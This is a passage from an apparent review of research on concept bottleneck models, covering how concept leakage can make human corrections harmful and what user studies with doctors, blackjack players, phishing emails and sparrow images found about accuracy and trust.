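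| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Classifier's prediction identified | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Participants were hardly better at identifying the classifier's prediction with concepts than with examples, and they took longer. When they chose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts, whereas the usual CBM on CUB has 112. The 32-concept limit comes mostly from the stated preferences, since recognition had already fallen at 16 concepts and no participants worked with 64.

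Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present, whereas simulated interventions assume that they miss none.

### When a correct intervention does harm

Simulated interventions on CUB usually insert class-level concept labels, so they can correct the breast pattern of a bird photographed from behind. A person can't see the breast in that photograph. If she marks "striped breast" as absent for a species that normally has one, she moves the concept scores away from the species' class-level labels, and the label predictor may do worse than it would with the simulated correction.

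Leakage can make an intervention fail even when the person and the dataset agree. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is the tumour's grade, but the treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of its concepts. Training can therefore push information about the spread into the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade overwrites that information too, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

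*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage in a way that shows how much accuracy is at stake:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

When someone corrects every concept in a plain CBM, its label predictor receives only true values, so its accuracy must fall by at least Λ. For example, if a CBM is 85% accurate but the true concept values allow at most 60%, correcting every concept lowers its accuracy by at least 25 points. Skirzyński and colleagues' CLIP-based model lost about 40 points this way.

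*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares a leaky model with one trained to reduce leakage. Inserting true concept values lowered the leaky model's accuracy but not the other's. An independently trained CBM improved at first, then levelled off and lost a little accuracy after several corrections.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues, in part, that a hidden channel can preserve leaked information during an intervention. But *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation, don't guarantee safe interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga, who proposed those conditions, co-wrote the 2026 paper.

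For example, suppose a bird belongs to species A if its wing is red and to species B otherwise. The red-wing score is wrong on one photograph in ten, and a hidden neuron is 1 on exactly those photographs. The label predictor learns to reverse the score whenever the neuron is 1.

| Wing | Red-wing score | Hidden neuron | Prediction | Prediction after correcting the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | A (right) | A (right) |
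| Red | 0 | 1 | A (right) | B (wrong) |
| Not red | 0 | 0 | B (right) | B (right) |
| Not red | 1 | 1 | B (right) | A (wrong) |

Sufficiency holds, because someone who knows the wing's true colour learns nothing more about the species from the neuron or the photograph. Localisation also holds, because the score and the neuron together are as informative as the true concept. But correcting a wrong score always turns a right prediction into a wrong one, because the neuron stays at 1.

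Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as the resulting change in average task loss:

η(S) = loss after correcting S − loss before any correction

Their theorem shows that η can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds. The result applies to squared error, which has no upper limit. It proves that harmful corrections are possible, but not that they are common in trained networks.

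In their experiments, harm was more common when the concept list was incomplete. The added loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed trains the model for the case where someone has corrected every concept. It reduced harm in that case but didn't reliably prevent it when only some concepts had been corrected, as will always be true for a user who checks a few out of 112. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any single correction that raises the loss. They report that using the two losses together made harmful partial corrections much rarer and smaller, while preserving concept and task accuracy.

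### Doctors and blackjack players

Furby ran two studies in which people made the corrections themselves. In the first, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw a CBM's diagnosis and 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider for changing its score. Half the doctors also saw saliency maps. The model's concept predictor started from ImageNet weights.

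The model was right on 70% of the photographs and the doctors on 78%. Seven doctors used the sliders and made 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Their changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores but did not improve the model's diagnoses. Doctors who used the sliders were about as accurate as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). The group with saliency maps was more accurate than the group without (81.7% and 75.0%), but with six doctors in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

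Furby suggests that the model relied on different concepts from those the doctors chose to correct. Leakage is an unlikely explanation, because he trained the model independently, so its label predictor never learned from predicted scores. The sliders may also partly explain the poor response, since fewer than half the changes switched a concept between present and absent. Parisini and colleagues call a CBM's response to interventions the only robust indicator of its interpretability, but a poor response to human interventions can have causes other than leakage.

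The second study had 104 participants, mostly university students and staff, who played 15 games of blackjack. After the first game, a CBM suggested each move, using concepts such as the total of the player's cards. Half the participants had an accurate model. The other half had a model trained on cards with differently designed aces and sevens, so it often misread the aces and sevens in the game. The table shows how often participants made the best move according to a standard strategy guide.

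| What participants saw | Accurate model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and three concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, all concepts and sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, all concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| The same with saliency maps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| The same with saliency maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

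In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) found that showing concepts without sliders improved play, with a p-value of 0.042. That value comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. Using the sliders made no significant difference overall. It seemed to help with the flawed model, but the groups were small and participants chose whether to use the sliders. The paper accordingly concludes that concepts without interventions had a similar effect on accuracy.

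The sliders may have done more to help people understand the model. Of the 13 people who had the flawed model and sliders but no saliency maps, seven described part of the model's fault in their written comments. Only two of 13 did so when they saw just the suggested move, and two of 13 when they saw concepts they couldn't change. Nobody identified the whole fault. The comments were optional, so some people may have noticed more than they wrote.

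### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues avoided several of these problems in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). They analysed answers from 705 people in two experiments and included a group with no AI support. In one experiment, participants had to distinguish phishing emails from legitimate ones, and in the other, two sparrow species in CUB. The model used only six concepts, each shown as present or absent. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

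| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Class and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support helped, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between them. But when the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the predicted class. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, and neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the predicted class.

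People were more likely to change a concept when the model had got it wrong. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept, and 79% when they changed none. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more open to interpretation, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, and changing a concept made no significant difference to accuracy.

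About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the sparrow analysis, accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people shown only the predicted class. This is their main evidence that interaction itself helps, but people who try the controls may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out such participants made no difference in the email task. That makes self-selection less likely to explain the whole gain, but careful people might benefit more from inspecting a bird than from rereading an email.

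The sparrow experiment was also easier than ordinary use of a CBM on CUB, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. Even then, people who could adjust the concepts were right on only 60% of the birds that the model misclassified, compared with about 69% for people without support, by a rough calculation from the averages. The difference was not significant, but the model's wrong answers may have misled people even when they could inspect its concepts.

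### What counts as trust

Furby measured trust by how often people gave the same answer as the model. When the doctors left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 82% of the time, although the model was right on only 70% of the photographs. He interprets this as over-trust. But a doctor can agree with the model without being influenced by it if both misread the same photographs, and the study had no group that worked without the model.

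His account of the blackjack results has a similar problem. Players agreed with the model more often when they used the sliders. For the accurate model, he calls this over-trust because their play didn't improve. But that model was right about 99% of the time, so agreeing with its original suggestions could hardly have hurt them. A more likely reason their play didn't improve is that some players changed correct concepts to see what would happen and then followed the altered suggestion.

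Bogani and colleagues used a questionnaire instead and found no significant difference in overall trust between the three kinds of support. Compared with people who saw only the predicted class, those who changed concepts gave a lower rating on one question, whether the system could do better than a novice. Seeing the model's mistakes may have made them more realistic about it. Separating justified trust from misplaced trust requires comparing how much people rely on correct and incorrect predictions, as Bogani and colleagues do in their accuracy analysis.

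None of these user studies compared a well-grounded CBM with a badly grounded one. If a model correctly infers the breast pattern from the head, a user has no error to correct and no reason to become suspicious. Researchers could test whether concept explanations help people notice such shortcuts by taking two models with equal concept accuracy but different grounding, giving one to each of two groups, and showing both groups birds on which the shortcut fails.
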